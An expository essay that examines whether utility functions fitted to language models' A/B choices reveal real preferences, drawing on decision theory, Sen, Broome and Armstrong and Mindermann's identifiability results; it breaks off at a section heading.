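# Do utility functions fitted to language models' choices reveal preferences?

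## How a utility function is inferred from choices

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Economists and psychologists can't observe these numbers directly, so they infer them from choices. They offer a person pairs of options, record which one the person picks from each pair, and look for numbers that fit the picks. In recent years researchers have done the same with language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, drew pairs from 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", put them to 23 models and fitted a utility function to each model's answers. They concluded that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense". That is a strong conclusion to draw from answers of "A" or "B", and whether it follows depends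 on the assumptions behind each step from answers to numbers.

### From a ranking to numbers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as an agent's subjective evaluation of one item compared with another. The basic relation is "at least as good as". An agent strictly prefers x to y if she considers x at least as good as y but does not consider y at least as good as x. If she considers each at least as good as the other, she is indifferent between them.

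A set of such comparisons forms a ranking only if it is complete and transitive. Completeness means that, for any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. The usual argument for transitivity is that an agent who violates it can be led to lose money. For example, a stamp collector might prefer stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and be willing to pay ten cents for any swap she favours. If she starts with A, a dealer can charge her to swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A, which leaves her with her original stamp and thirty cents less.

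If preferences are complete and transitive and the list of outcomes is finite, we can build a utility function by assigning each outcome the number of outcomes on the list, including itself, that it is at least as good as. With five outcomes and no ties, the best gets 5 and the worst gets 1. Tied outcomes get the same number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states that, on a finite set, a utility function representing the preferences exists if and only if they are complete and transitive.

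A function of this kind is *ordinal*, meaning that only the order of its numbers matters. If 1, 2 and 3 represent a ranking, so do 1, 2 and 1,000. Averaging such numbers makes no sense. Suppose one gamble offers even chances of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another offers even chances of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The first averages 3 and the second 2.5. Renumbering the top outcome from 5 to 10 keeps the order the same but raises the second gamble's average to 5, which is higher than the first's.

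Completeness is the more doubtful condition, at least for a varied list of outcomes. Someone may be unable to say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. Reflection settles some comparisons like this, and others could be settled in more than one way. Some may never be settled, because the agent has no common basis for comparing the two losses. A forced choice, which allows only the answers "A" or "B", hides these gaps because it yields an answer for every pair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory points out that if "preference" just means a disposition to choose, completeness holds automatically whenever the agent has to choose. A full set of answers from a model is therefore no evidence that the model ranks every pair in any richer sense.

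### What lotteries add

A ranking doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another. To measure this, Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944 used lotteries, which are options that yield different outcomes with known probabilities.

Suppose you rank three holiday destinations, with Amsterdam at the bottom, Bangkok in the middle and Cardiff at the top. We give Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1. To find Bangkok's utility, we offer you a choice between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery whose prizes are Amsterdam and Cardiff, and raise the chance of Cardiff until you are indifferent between the two. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok's utility is 0.75. This equals the lottery's *expected utility*, which is the sum of each prize's utility times its probability.

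This procedure assumes that you evaluate lotteries by their expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed which preferences can be described this way. The preferences must be complete and transitive, and they must also satisfy continuity (if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B) and independence (mixing the same third prize, at the same probability, into two options does not change which of them is better). An agent whose preferences over lotteries meet all four conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility, and its utility function is unique up to the choice of a zero point and a unit, as with a temperature scale. If Amsterdam is at 1 and Cardiff is at 5, Bangkok has to be at 4. Under either numbering, the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff. A function with this property is called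 *cardinal*, and its scale is an interval scale.

The zero and the unit of a utility function are arbitrary, so utilities cannot be compared between agents. If an outcome has a utility of 4 for one person and 2 for another, this does not show that the first person cares more about it. The same is true of two language models.

People often violate independence. In a case that the economist Maurice Allais made famous, many people choose a sure $2,400 over a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. No assignment of utilities to these sums makes both choices maximise expected utility, and many people who choose this way see nothing wrong with it.

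Scholars have also long disagreed about what the scale measures even when the axioms hold. Quiggin (2002), in *Expected utility*, recalls that the statistician Leonard Savage warned against confusing this utility function with an older notion of utility in riskless situations, and that the economist Kenneth Arrow called cardinal utility under certainty "a meaningless concept". If they are right, the 0.75 describes how you gamble over the three cities, not how much you would enjoy Bangkok.

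### Whether an answer is a choice

Researchers distinguish *revealed* preferences, which they infer from what an agent chooses, from *stated* preferences, which they get by asking. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without reference to mental states. Economists have largely not followed him, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences, and most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains choices and is distinct from them.

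For people, the distinction between revealed and stated preferences is fairly clear. A shopper who pays extra for fair-trade coffee reveals a preference, while one who tells a survey that she would pay extra states one. A language model produces text in both cases. Mazeika and colleagues describe their main method as one of stated preferences, which fits because they ask the model which of two states of the world it would prefer, and its answer brings about neither. In an appendix, however, they describe the same kind of answer as showing "revealed preferences".

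In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) ask models to choose between two investment portfolios, each with an expected return and a degree of risk, and treat the one-letter answer as a revealed preference. They argue that the letter comes from the model's actual selection rule, which the researcher can inspect. They also argue that firms and households increasingly delegate financial decisions to such models, which then act by producing text.

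There is some support for treating a verbal answer as one more piece of behaviour, and some for treating it as a report by someone with privileged access to her own mind. The second view assumes that the speaker has a mind. Philosophers who hold that preferences are mental states commonly deny that machines have them, while granting that a machine's behaviour may look like choice from a ranking. Functionalists, who identify a preference by the role it plays in producing behaviour, would say that a machine has preferences if the best theory of its behaviour required them.

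The model's answer can reasonably be called a choice, but it is only a choice of the letter "A" in reply to one prompt. Calling the preference "revealed" does not establish that the same model would buy the same portfolio if it had access to a brokerage account.

### How a language model arrives at "A"

A language model produces text one *token* at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark from a fixed vocabulary. At each step it processes all the text so far and computes a raw score, a *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

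$$P(i) = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

Here $u_i$ is the logit of token $i$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $\tau$ is the *temperature*, which the person or company running the model can usually set. The software then samples a token, which means drawing one at random according to these probabilities.

The relative odds of "A" and "B" depend only on the gap between their logits and on the temperature. If the logit of "A" is higher by 1, then among answers that are either "A" or "B", the model gives "A" about 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% at temperature 0.5, and 62% at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the token with the highest logit approaches 100%, even if the gap is small.

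A single answer is thus one draw from a distribution, and researchers try to measure the distribution. Mazeika and colleagues mostly gave a model each prompt ten times at temperature 1, with the two options in both orders. Buchanan and Foster read the two options' logits from a single run when a model's weights are public, and sample repeatedly when they are not. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, cite evidence that people also vary, repeating their answer to the same risky choice only about 75–85% of the time.

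Long before language models, economists used random utility models to describe people whose choices vary. In these models, each option's utility has a chance component that changes from one choice to the next, and the person picks whichever option has the higher utility at the time. In Chen and Liu's version, a fixed part represents what the person really prefers, and a random error represents lapses of attention, passing moods or a misread question. (Mazeika and colleagues instead draw each option's utility from a normal distribution.) An option with a slightly higher fixed part is chosen slightly more than half the time, so the choice frequencies give information about the size of the gap, which a single answer cannot.

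If the errors follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the resulting choice probabilities match the softmax formula exactly. The logit takes the place of the fixed part, and the temperature sets the spread of the error. Buchanan and Foster build their method on this match. The match holds for any logits, even those of an untrained network, because it is a property of the softmax. The "utilities" it gives belong to the tokens "A" and "B" within one prompt. To count as the utility of an outcome, such as a portfolio, the number has to stay the same when the outcome is given the other label or compared with a different alternative. Buchanan and Foster accept this and treat such stability as something to test.

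An agent that is indifferent between all outcomes has complete preferences in the textbook sense, so completeness does not require decisiveness. Mazeika and colleagues, however, take a model's growing decisiveness, its tendency to favour one outcome strongly and consistently, as a sign that its preferences are becoming more complete. A model that splits its choices 50–50 could be indifferent or have no view, and the choice frequencies alone are not enough to tell which.

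Behavioural economists have names for several ways in which choices can depend on something other than the outcomes. An *order effect* is a change in the choice when the same two options swap places. *Position bias* is a consistent tendency to choose the option in a particular place or with a particular label. A *framing effect* is a change in the choice when the same options are described in different but equivalent words. A *preference reversal* occurs when the chooser picks x over y but puts a higher value on y when asked to price or rate them. Choices satisfy *invariance* if they stay the same when only irrelevant features of the question change.

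### A model that picks whatever comes first

Suppose a researcher asks a model to choose between x and y. She lists x first, as option A, and the model answers "A". She then swaps the two and asks again, and the model again answers "A", which now means y. The model picked the first option both times, so it is unclear which of the two it prefers, if either.

A model that answers "A" whichever option is listed first may be indifferent between x and y. The question didn't allow the answer "equal", and always saying "A" is one way to answer when neither option is preferred. Mazeika and colleagues interpret real cases of this pattern as indifference. They average over the two orders, get a 50–50 split, and so assign x and y about the same utility.

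But the model may also lean towards x, and position bias may hide this. Suppose first place adds 2 to an option's logit and being x adds 0.5. The gap is then 2.5 in favour of x when x comes first, and 1.5 in favour of y when y does. At a temperature near zero, the model picks the first option every time, as an indifferent model might. At temperature 1, it would pick x about 92% of the time when x comes first and 18% when it comes second, an average of 55%. Sampling many answers in each order could therefore reveal the lean, but one answer in each order would not.

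The model may also have no attitude to x or y, and have given a letter only because it was forced to choose. Or one could argue that it has a firm preference for whichever option is listed first. If we describe the options as "x, listed first" and "y, listed second", a function that assigns a utility of 1 to anything in first place and 0 to anything in second place fits both answers without error, but it contains no information about x or y.

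All of these accounts fit the two answers, so the fit gives no reason to choose between them. A researcher can distinguish them by adding a small but clear benefit to y and asking again in both orders. A model that was truly indifferent should now pick y both times. A model with a strong position bias would keep picking the first option until the benefit was large enough to outweigh the bias, and a model whose only preference was for the first position would pick the first option however large the benefit. Fitted utility functions for real models rest on thousands of answers rather than two, but they raise the same question of what a researcher needs, besides numbers that fit the answers, before she can say that the model prefers x to y.

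## Three ways to rationalise any pattern of choices

To *rationalise* a set of choices is to find a utility function under which those choices are the best or most likely ones. We can do this for any set of choices if we are free to change any one of three things: how we describe the options, how many rankings we attribute to the model, or how we suppose it gets from a ranking to an answer. We can therefore rationalise even the answers of the model that always picks the first option, which picks x over y when x comes first and y over x when y comes first.

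### Redescribing the options

As the previous section showed, one utility function fits both of the model's answers if "x, listed first" and "x, listed second" are different outcomes. The same method works for any answers to any list of questions. We can describe each option as "x, as offered in question 12", and give a utility of 1 to every option the model picked and 0 to every option it rejected. No outcome then appears in more than one question, so no answer can contradict another. Even the stamp collector's circular preferences become coherent, because "A when the alternative was B" and "A when the alternative was C" are now different outcomes.

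This is sometimes the right thing to do, even though it looks like cheating. Suppose a host offers a guest two slices of cake and she takes the smaller one. He then offers the same two slices with a third, larger than both, and she takes the slice she passed over. She has broken a basic rule of consistent choice, the *contraction property*, which requires that an option chosen from a large menu also be chosen from any smaller menu that contains it. No single ranking of the slices produces both choices, but they make sense if she thinks it rude to take the largest slice on the plate.

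The economist Amartya Sen used this example to attack the whole idea of internal consistency. In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Sen (1993) argued that we can't tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. In another of his examples, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would stay at home if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine. She learns something about her host from the second menu, and tea with him becomes less attractive.

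Forced choices between two options can't break the contraction property, since removing one option leaves nothing to choose between. They can still form cycles, or flip when the options swap places, and Sen's point applies to those cases too. A diner who picks whichever dish the waiter mentions first may believe that waiters start with the best one. A language model might conceivably treat the order of the options as a similar hint, but we couldn't tell from its answers alone.

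It is hard to know when to stop redescribing outcomes. *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2021) criticises this practice in detail. We can describe the guest's options as "the small slice, leaving the medium one" on the first occasion and "the small slice, leaving the medium and the large one" on the second. The two menus then have nothing in common, so the contraction property holds only because it no longer applies to them. Baccelli and Mongin call this logical triviality. They want the redescription, together with the axiom, to imply the puzzling choice. They also quote the psychologist Amos Tversky, who warned in 1975 that without constraints on how we interpret outcomes, the theory becomes empty both as a description of choice and as a guide to it.

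Some redescriptions of the options predict more than others. Redescribing an option "as offered in question 12" predicts nothing about question 13. Redescribing it as "listed first" predicts that the model will keep picking the first option, which could turn out to be wrong. This makes it a better account of the model's behaviour, but it still doesn't tell us whether the model prefers x to y.

A theorist can also redescribe only some of the outcomes that need it. In Maurice Allais's problem from the previous section, many people choose the sure sum over the gamble but then prefer the riskier of two long shots. A popular defence of these people is that "nothing" is a different outcome in the two cases, because someone who ends up with nothing after turning down a sure $2,400 will feel much more regret than someone who took one long shot over another. If the theorist relabels the first outcome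 "nothing, with regret", the pair of choices no longer violates expected utility theory. Baccelli and Mongin object that a person so prone to regret should also regret taking the sure money when she learns that the gamble would have paid $2,500. Once the theorist adds that regret too, whether the defence works depends on the relative strength of the regrets. The defence appeared to work because the theorist put regret only where he needed it. This is *ad hoc fitting*: choosing the descriptions of options, the error terms or the exclusions after seeing the choices, so that a utility function fits them.

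The philosopher John Broome proposed limiting redescription by counting two outcomes as distinct exactly when some difference between them would give a rational person grounds for preferring one. The guest's outcomes are distinct under this rule, since it is reasonable to care about manners. But whether a question mentions a parrot first or second gives no grounds for preferring it, so the first-listed model's two answers conflict.

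I think most people would accept both verdicts, but neither comes from the choices.

Someone had to decide that manners are worth caring about and that position in a list is not. It is harder to decide whether "a stranger dies because you acted" is a different outcome from "a stranger dies because you did nothing". Many moral philosophers think it rational to care about the difference, and many others think it isn't. A researcher who applies Broome's rule to a model's choices about such cases has to take a side before she can say whether the choices are consistent.

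Broome's rule restricts redescription exactly to the extent that it brings in a judgement about values. Baccelli and Mongin distinguish a thin notion of rationality, which requires only that an agent's choices cohere with her desires, from a thick one, which requires the desires themselves to be justified. A model that always picks the first-listed option is rational in the thin sense, because a desire for whatever is listed first is as good as any other. It fails the thick standard only because we have judged that desire to be unreasonable.

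The philosopher James Dreier objects that even if some reasonable desire would make sense of the choices, the agent may not have that desire. The guest might know nothing about manners and have chosen at random. This suggests a different rule, under which two outcomes count as different only if the agent actually prefers one to the other. Dreier proposes asking her whether she does. Baccelli and Mongin think this may work for cake but doubt it would work for Allais's gambles, where the theorist's relabelled outcomes might mean little to the person choosing. The problem is worse with a language model, because if we ask it whether it cares about the order of the options, its answer is more text, and we were trying to find out whether such text reveals a preference.

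Other writers prefer to state the restriction explicitly. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, respond to Sen by making rationalisability conditional on an external norm, such as the rule against taking the largest slice. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, commenting on Baccelli and Mongin, would keep the simple expected utility rule and constrain the utility function. In both proposals, the empirical content comes from the norm or the constraint. Likewise, a statistical test can reject a utility function only after the researcher has decided which outcomes count as the same.

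### Utility over whole histories

Redescription became an issue in AI safety through an argument about advanced AI systems. Some researchers held that such systems would have coherent preferences, since an incoherent agent can be led to lose money, as the stamp collector was, and that they would therefore pursue goals. In 2018 Rohin Shah objected in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* that having coherent preferences doesn't imply pursuing goals. Any behaviour maximises some utility function if the function can range over whole histories, meaning everything that happens from start to finish, including what the agent does. One such function assigns 1 to the history in which the agent does what it actually does, and 0 to all the others.

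Grace (2021) gives the example of a creature that just twitches on the ground. It maximises a utility function that rewards exactly those twitches, but nobody would say on that basis that it is pursuing a goal. Losing money need not be a sign of incoherence either. An air traveller who pays to fly out and back ends up where she started with less money, but she doesn't feel cheated, because she wanted the trip. The version of the essay credited to AI Impacts suggests that the twitching creature might always be like this, caring about whole histories rather than where it ends up.

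*Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) concludes that Shah is broadly correct, though the issue is more complex than he makes out. Defenders of the original argument reply that nobody expects such utility functions in practice. Training that grades a system on results will tend to remove circular behaviour, so a trained system is more likely to care about results than about some intricate history. That may well be true, but it doesn't follow from the fact that a utility function fits. It needs evidence about how training shapes systems.

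The same construction covers a language model's answers. We can define the history as the whole transcript, including the wording of each question and the order of the options, and assign a utility of 1 to the transcript the model produced. Mazeika and colleagues avoid this by assigning utilities to the outcomes described in the questions, regardless of the order of the options. Their fit could therefore have failed, whereas a fit over transcripts always succeeds. But they chose to leave order out of the outcomes, and the model's answers did not require that choice.

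### Adding orderings

Suppose we treat x as the same option wherever it appears in the question. We can still rationalise the pattern of choosing whichever option is listed first by giving the model two rankings. It ranks x above y when x is listed first, and y above x when y is listed first. Each answer is then the best one under the ranking that applies to that question.

Economists describe a complete pattern of choices by a *choice function*, which picks one option from every possible menu drawn from a finite list. A single ordering explains the whole function only if the choices satisfy the contraction property. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, allow several orderings and require each choice to be the top option on its menu according to at least one of them. They prove that N − 1 orderings always suffice for a list of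 N options.

The proof starts with any option b that the agent does not choose from the full list. Each other option a gets an ordering with a at the top and b second, which makes N − 1 orderings. If the agent chooses some a other than b from a menu, the ordering with a at the top explains the choice. If she chooses b, the menu must be missing at least one option, because she does not choose b from the full list. In the ordering with a missing option at the top, b ranks highest among the options on the menu, so that ordering explains the choice.

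Suppose the guest, choosing among the three slices of cake, takes the second-largest slice from every menu. Two orderings are enough to explain her choices. Ranking medium first, small second and large third explains why she takes the medium slice from all three, the medium slice over the large one, and the small slice over the large one. Ranking large first, small second and medium third explains why she takes the small slice over the medium one. Neither ordering has anything to do with manners, and it would be strange to say that she sometimes puts the large slice first.

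Kalai and colleagues say that the more orderings an explanation needs, the less meaningful it is. They also show that the share of choice functions that can be explained with fewer than N − 1 orderings shrinks to zero as N grows. So if two or three orderings explain an agent's choices from a long list of options, her choices are unusual, and those orderings may help to describe how. *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* takes a similar approach to a class of models in which several utility functions jointly determine each choice and are combined in a way that depends on the menu. It shows that, under one further assumption, at most five utility functions, or "reasons", are generally needed for each "mistake".

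The count is only a rough guide, though, because simple procedures can need many orderings. If the guest always takes the second-best option from a list of 500, the minimum is nine orderings (the logarithm of 500 to base 2, rounded up). If a voter always picks the median candidate on a left–right scale from a list of 500, Kalai and colleagues prove that the minimum is between 366 and 478. They suggest that a better explanation might be that the voter tries to balance two fixed, opposed considerations in every choice.

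A single ordering doesn't show that the agent has a single motive, either. A diner might order the tastiest dish if any dish on the menu is tasty enough, and otherwise order the cheapest. She considers both taste and price, but one ordering fits all her choices: the dishes above her threshold ranked by taste, followed by the rest ranked by price. Kalai and colleagues give the general form of this example. The number of orderings therefore measures the complexity of the choices, and we can't infer the number of motives from it.

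When researchers offer a language model only pairs of options, two orderings are always enough to fit its choices, however many options there are. One can be alphabetical and the other its reverse. Whichever option in a pair the model picks, one of the two orderings ranks it higher. Two orderings therefore fit the answers of a model that picks at random just as well as those of a model with two real points of view.

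A rule for when each ordering applies could give the extra orderings some content. Kalai and colleagues make this point about a diner from Luce and Raiffa's *Games and Decisions* (1957), who chooses chicken when the menu offers steak and chicken, but steak when it also offers frogs' legs. Two orderings explain his choices well because it is easy to state when he uses each. He uses one when frogs' legs are on the menu, perhaps because they are a sign of a good kitchen, and the other when they aren't. Anyone who fits several orderings to a language model needs to state a rule of this kind without looking at the model's answers, which excludes using whichever ordering agrees with them.

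Hedges, Oliva and colleagues (2015), in *Higher-Order Decision Theory*, object to both extended outcomes and multiple orderings. They argue that in each case the economist manipulates the problem until the agent appears to maximise something, even when the description of her decision process makes it clear that she doesn't. They would rather model the procedure directly, using rules such as "take the second-best" or "take the median". This describes more accurately how people choose, but allowing any procedure gives us another way to fit the data.

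### Freeing the planner

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) analyses the case where both an agent's preferences and its decision procedure are unknown. The paper is about AI systems that try to learn what humans want by watching them, but its argument applies to any agent.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe the agent with three objects. The *policy*, π, gives the agent's action in each situation. The *reward function*, R, assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each situation, and represents what the agent wants. The *planner*, p, is the decision procedure that turns a reward function into a policy, and contains all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the observed behaviour if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already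 knows the whole policy, so she can predict every action perfectly and would gain nothing from observing more behaviour.

Their first theorem states that for every policy π and every reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. The one-line proof uses a planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. So if we know nothing about the planner, the agent's behaviour is compatible with its wanting anything.

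One could dismiss that planner as a mathematical trick, so Armstrong and Mindermann go on to list three particularly simple pairs that fit any policy. They call them *degenerate*. For the model that answers "A" in both orders, the pairs look like this:

| Planner | Reward for "A" | Reward for "B" | What the model wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: answers "A" whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
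| Greedy: gives the answer with the higher immediate reward | 1 | 0 | To answer "A" |
| Anti-greedy: gives the answer with the lower immediate reward | −1 | 0 | To avoid answering "A" |

All three predict the same answers in every case. The greedy pair uses the redescription trick again, since it assumes a perfect maximiser and attributes the whole pattern to the model's preferences. The indifferent pair attributes the whole pattern to the planner instead. The accounts we would normally take seriously attribute part of the pattern to each. One example is a mild preference for x combined with a strong pull towards the first option, but a mild preference for y with the same pull would fit the two answers equally well.

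The anti-greedy pair is one case of a general result. If (p, R) fits the behaviour, so does (−p, −R), where −p is the planner that treats every reward function as its negative, because the two minus signs cancel. Even a model with no position bias, which picks x over y in both orders every time, may either prefer x and choose what it prefers or prefer y and reliably choose what it likes less.

The standard statistical models have the same symmetry. In the softmax form, the probability of picking x over y is

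$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_x - u_y)/\tau}}$$

where $u_x$ and $u_y$ are the utilities and $\tau$ is the temperature. Reverse the signs of both utilities and of the temperature, and every probability stays the same. Nobody fits a negative temperature, because it would describe a chooser that tends to pick the worse option. That is a sensible convention, but no amount of data on choices could have established it, and without it a perfect fit doesn't even tell us which end of the scale is the good one.

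### What a mistake could cost

Armstrong and Mindermann also ask how badly things could go for someone who acts on the wrong reward function. They measure this by *regret*, the difference between the reward that the best policy would have earned and the reward that the chosen policy earns:

$$\text{Reg}(\pi, R) = V_R^* - V_R^\pi$$

Here $V_R^*$ is the expected total reward under the best policy for R, and $V_R^\pi$ is the expected total under π. Drawing on earlier work by Everitt and colleagues, they show that for any policy a helper follows, there is some reward function for which the helper's regret is at least half the worst regret possible.

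A small case illustrates the bound. A helper has to give the model either x or y, and doesn't know which the model wants. At worst, the outcome it gives has a reward of −1 and the other a reward of 1, for a regret of 2. If the helper always gives x, it risks a regret of 2. If it tosses a coin, its expected regret is 1 whichever outcome is better, and no other strategy has a lower worst case. The helper can't use the behaviour it has observed to reduce this risk further.

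This result describes the worst case when no reward function has been ruled out. A helper with good grounds for ruling out most reward functions would do better, but it is unclear where those grounds could come from.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

Simplicity is the obvious way to choose between these explanations, since scientists always have more than one theory that fits their data and usually prefer the simplest. Occam's razor seems like it should rule out something as contrived as an anti-greedy planner.

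Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simpler explanations can't distinguish an agent's wants from their exact opposites. They measure an object's complexity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. If a planner p and a reward function R together fit the behaviour, we can turn a program for (p, R) into one for (−p, −R) by adding a short instruction that flips both signs. The same instruction turns a program for (−p, −R) into one for (p, R), so the shortest programs for the two pairs differ only slightly in length.

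The three degenerate pairs are also close to the simplest that fit the behaviour. Applying a fitting pair's planner to its reward function reproduces the policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Each degenerate pair is only slightly more complex than that, because it is little more than the policy with a short wrapper around it.

These results assume a reasonable programming language. Someone could design a language in which the correct pair is written "0" and all the others take millions of characters, but she would have to know the correct pair first. Armstrong and Mindermann require only that the language can express a few basic operations, such as flipping a sign or finding a maximum, in short programs. They consider other measures of simplicity, including some that count running time, and argue that these don't solve the problem either. Requiring the planner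 and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three standard degenerate pairs, but one could construct other degenerate pairs that split the complexity in any proportion.

They also make a stronger conjecture, that the pair we would consider reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones, so that a preference for simplicity would count against it. They argue that a reasonable account of a person has to specify her biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to include the size of this effect and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. None of that detail is needed to reproduce the behaviour, because the policy already includes it. The argument is plausible for humans, but it is less clear that it applies to every language model,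 since some models' biases might be simple to state. The result about reversed signs doesn't depend on the conjecture, and it applies equally to models and humans.

### Normative assumptions

People do work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they didn't learn from observed behaviour alone. These *normative assumptions*, as they call them, concern either which reward functions are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They compare this to David Hume's point that we can't derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

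*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) gives some examples of these assumptions. One is that if someone is red in the face and shouting insults at you, she is probably angry, and that this isn't a good thing. This is so obvious that we would hardly think to write it down. Other assumptions are about how to settle conflicts between a person's preferences, for instance by giving moral values more weight than tastes. Gorman and Armstrong compare the assumptions to labelled examples in machine learning, because an algorithm needs at least a few of them to learn human values from behaviour.

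The assumptions vary between people. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky's study of Allais's problem, in which participants disagreed about which choices were rational and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. If people can't agree on whether a choice about money is a mistake, two careful observers could watch the same agent and attribute different preferences to it.

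The theorems cover only what follows from an agent's policy, and other evidence about the agent can sometimes help identify its preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand, which only four tens could beat. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out that Bob probably doesn't have the tens. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have inferred from his confidence that he does have them. If we could read the algorithm she uses, we might find that it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the chance is above one half, which would suggest that she wants the money. If it instead estimated the chance from Bob's behaviour and called when it was *below* one half, that would suggest that she wants to flatter him.

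Even this assumes that the quantity labelled "chance of winning" in the algorithm represents her chance of winning. Human brains and neural networks have no such labels, so the researcher has to supply them.

### Fixing or learning the planner

Most people who fit utility functions get around the problem by assuming a planner, usually a noisily rational one that picks better options more often, with probabilities given by the softmax formula. Once the planner is fixed, the choices constrain the utilities. The choices can also contradict the assumed planner, because a given planner can't produce every policy. For example, a softmax planner with one utility for x and one for y can't favour x when the options are listed in one order and y when they are listed in the other.

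The assumed planner then determines how we interpret the failure. In the previous section's example, the first option's logit was ahead by 2.5 when x came first and by 1.5 when y did. If we assume that position and preference add up, the position bias is the average of the two gaps, 2, and the preference for x is half the difference between them, 0.5. But suppose the model is also biased towards familiar words, and x has the more familiar description. Then the same logits could come from a model that is indifferent between the outcomes, with the 0.5 due to the planner's bias towards familiar words. When Mazeika and colleagues average over the two orders, they are in effect assuming that whatever remains after position cancels out is preference.

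Armstrong and Mindermann point out that human errors are systematic, so a method that wrongly treats them as random noise will infer a preference from a repeated mistake. Researchers have responded by building specific biases into the planner, such as short-sightedness or a tendency to discount the future too steeply, and estimating these along with the preferences. This works only for the biases they include.

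A more ambitious idea is to learn the planner from data. Armstrong and Mindermann describe early work that starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit the behaviour of a systematically irrational agent. Another version trains the planner on cases where the reward function is known. For example, a researcher could tell a language model to pick whichever option earns more points, see how position or wording causes errors, and then correct for the same errors when she asks what it prefers. This seems promising, and she can check the corrections on new instructed choices. But it still assumes that the model makes the same errors when it follows an instruction as when it expresses a preference of its own, if it has any. The first method assumes that the agent is not too far from rational. Armstrong and Mindermann think progress will come from assumptions of this kind, and hope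 that a few of them, with enough data, will be sufficient.

### Charity

Philosophers discussed a version of this problem long before anyone applied it to machines. Donald Davidson asked how we could interpret a speaker whose language and beliefs are both unknown to us. He argued for a *principle of charity*, on which we can't begin unless we assume that she is largely coherent and that most of her beliefs are true. David Lewis extended the idea to desires. He thought we should attribute to a person the beliefs and desires that make reasonable sense of what she does, given her experience, and that are not too far from the ones she ought to have.

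The principle of charity rules out (−p, −R), because an agent that reliably does what it least wants makes no sense to us. On one view of what preferences are, charity is more than a convenient rule of thumb. If having a preference just *is* being best interpreted as having it, there is no hidden fact for a charitable interpreter to get wrong, and the anti-greedy agent was never a real possibility. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems would still be true, but they would show that behaviour doesn't fix preferences without principles of interpretation, which Davidson and Lewis would have been happy to accept.

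According to Mongin (2018), Lewis held that decision theory is just folk psychology, our ordinary way of explaining action by belief and desire, stated in formal language. Mongin rejects this as too simple. Even those who accept charity have to decide how much of it to extend. They need enough to rule out the degenerate pairs, but too much would lead them to reinterpret every mistake as an unusual desire. That repeats the redescription trick, and it faces Dreier's objection that the agent may not have the desire in question.

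We have a good idea of which of other people's choices reflect preferences and which are mistakes, because we share their needs, had a roughly similar upbringing, and know from our own case which mistakes are easy to make. Much less of this applies to a language model. If a model always answers "A", an interpreter will probably say that it is indifferent or biased, because no person could care about a letter for its own sake. Someone else might reply that a system trained to produce text could care more about letters than about parrots, and that it would be parochial to rule this out. They can't settle the matter by appealing to charity until they agree on what it would be reasonable for such a system to want.

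## Which utility claims can be tested

The claim that a model has a utility function is trivial if the researcher can interpret the model's choices freely, but it becomes testable once she accepts some restrictions. She has to decide in advance which options count as the same, so that "x, listed first" and "x, listed second" are both x, and she has to use one ranking for all the questions. She also has to restrict when the model counts as indifferent, because a function that gives every option the same number makes every pick one of the best available. Researchers usually do this by treating each pick as a strict preference.

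### Counting the rankings

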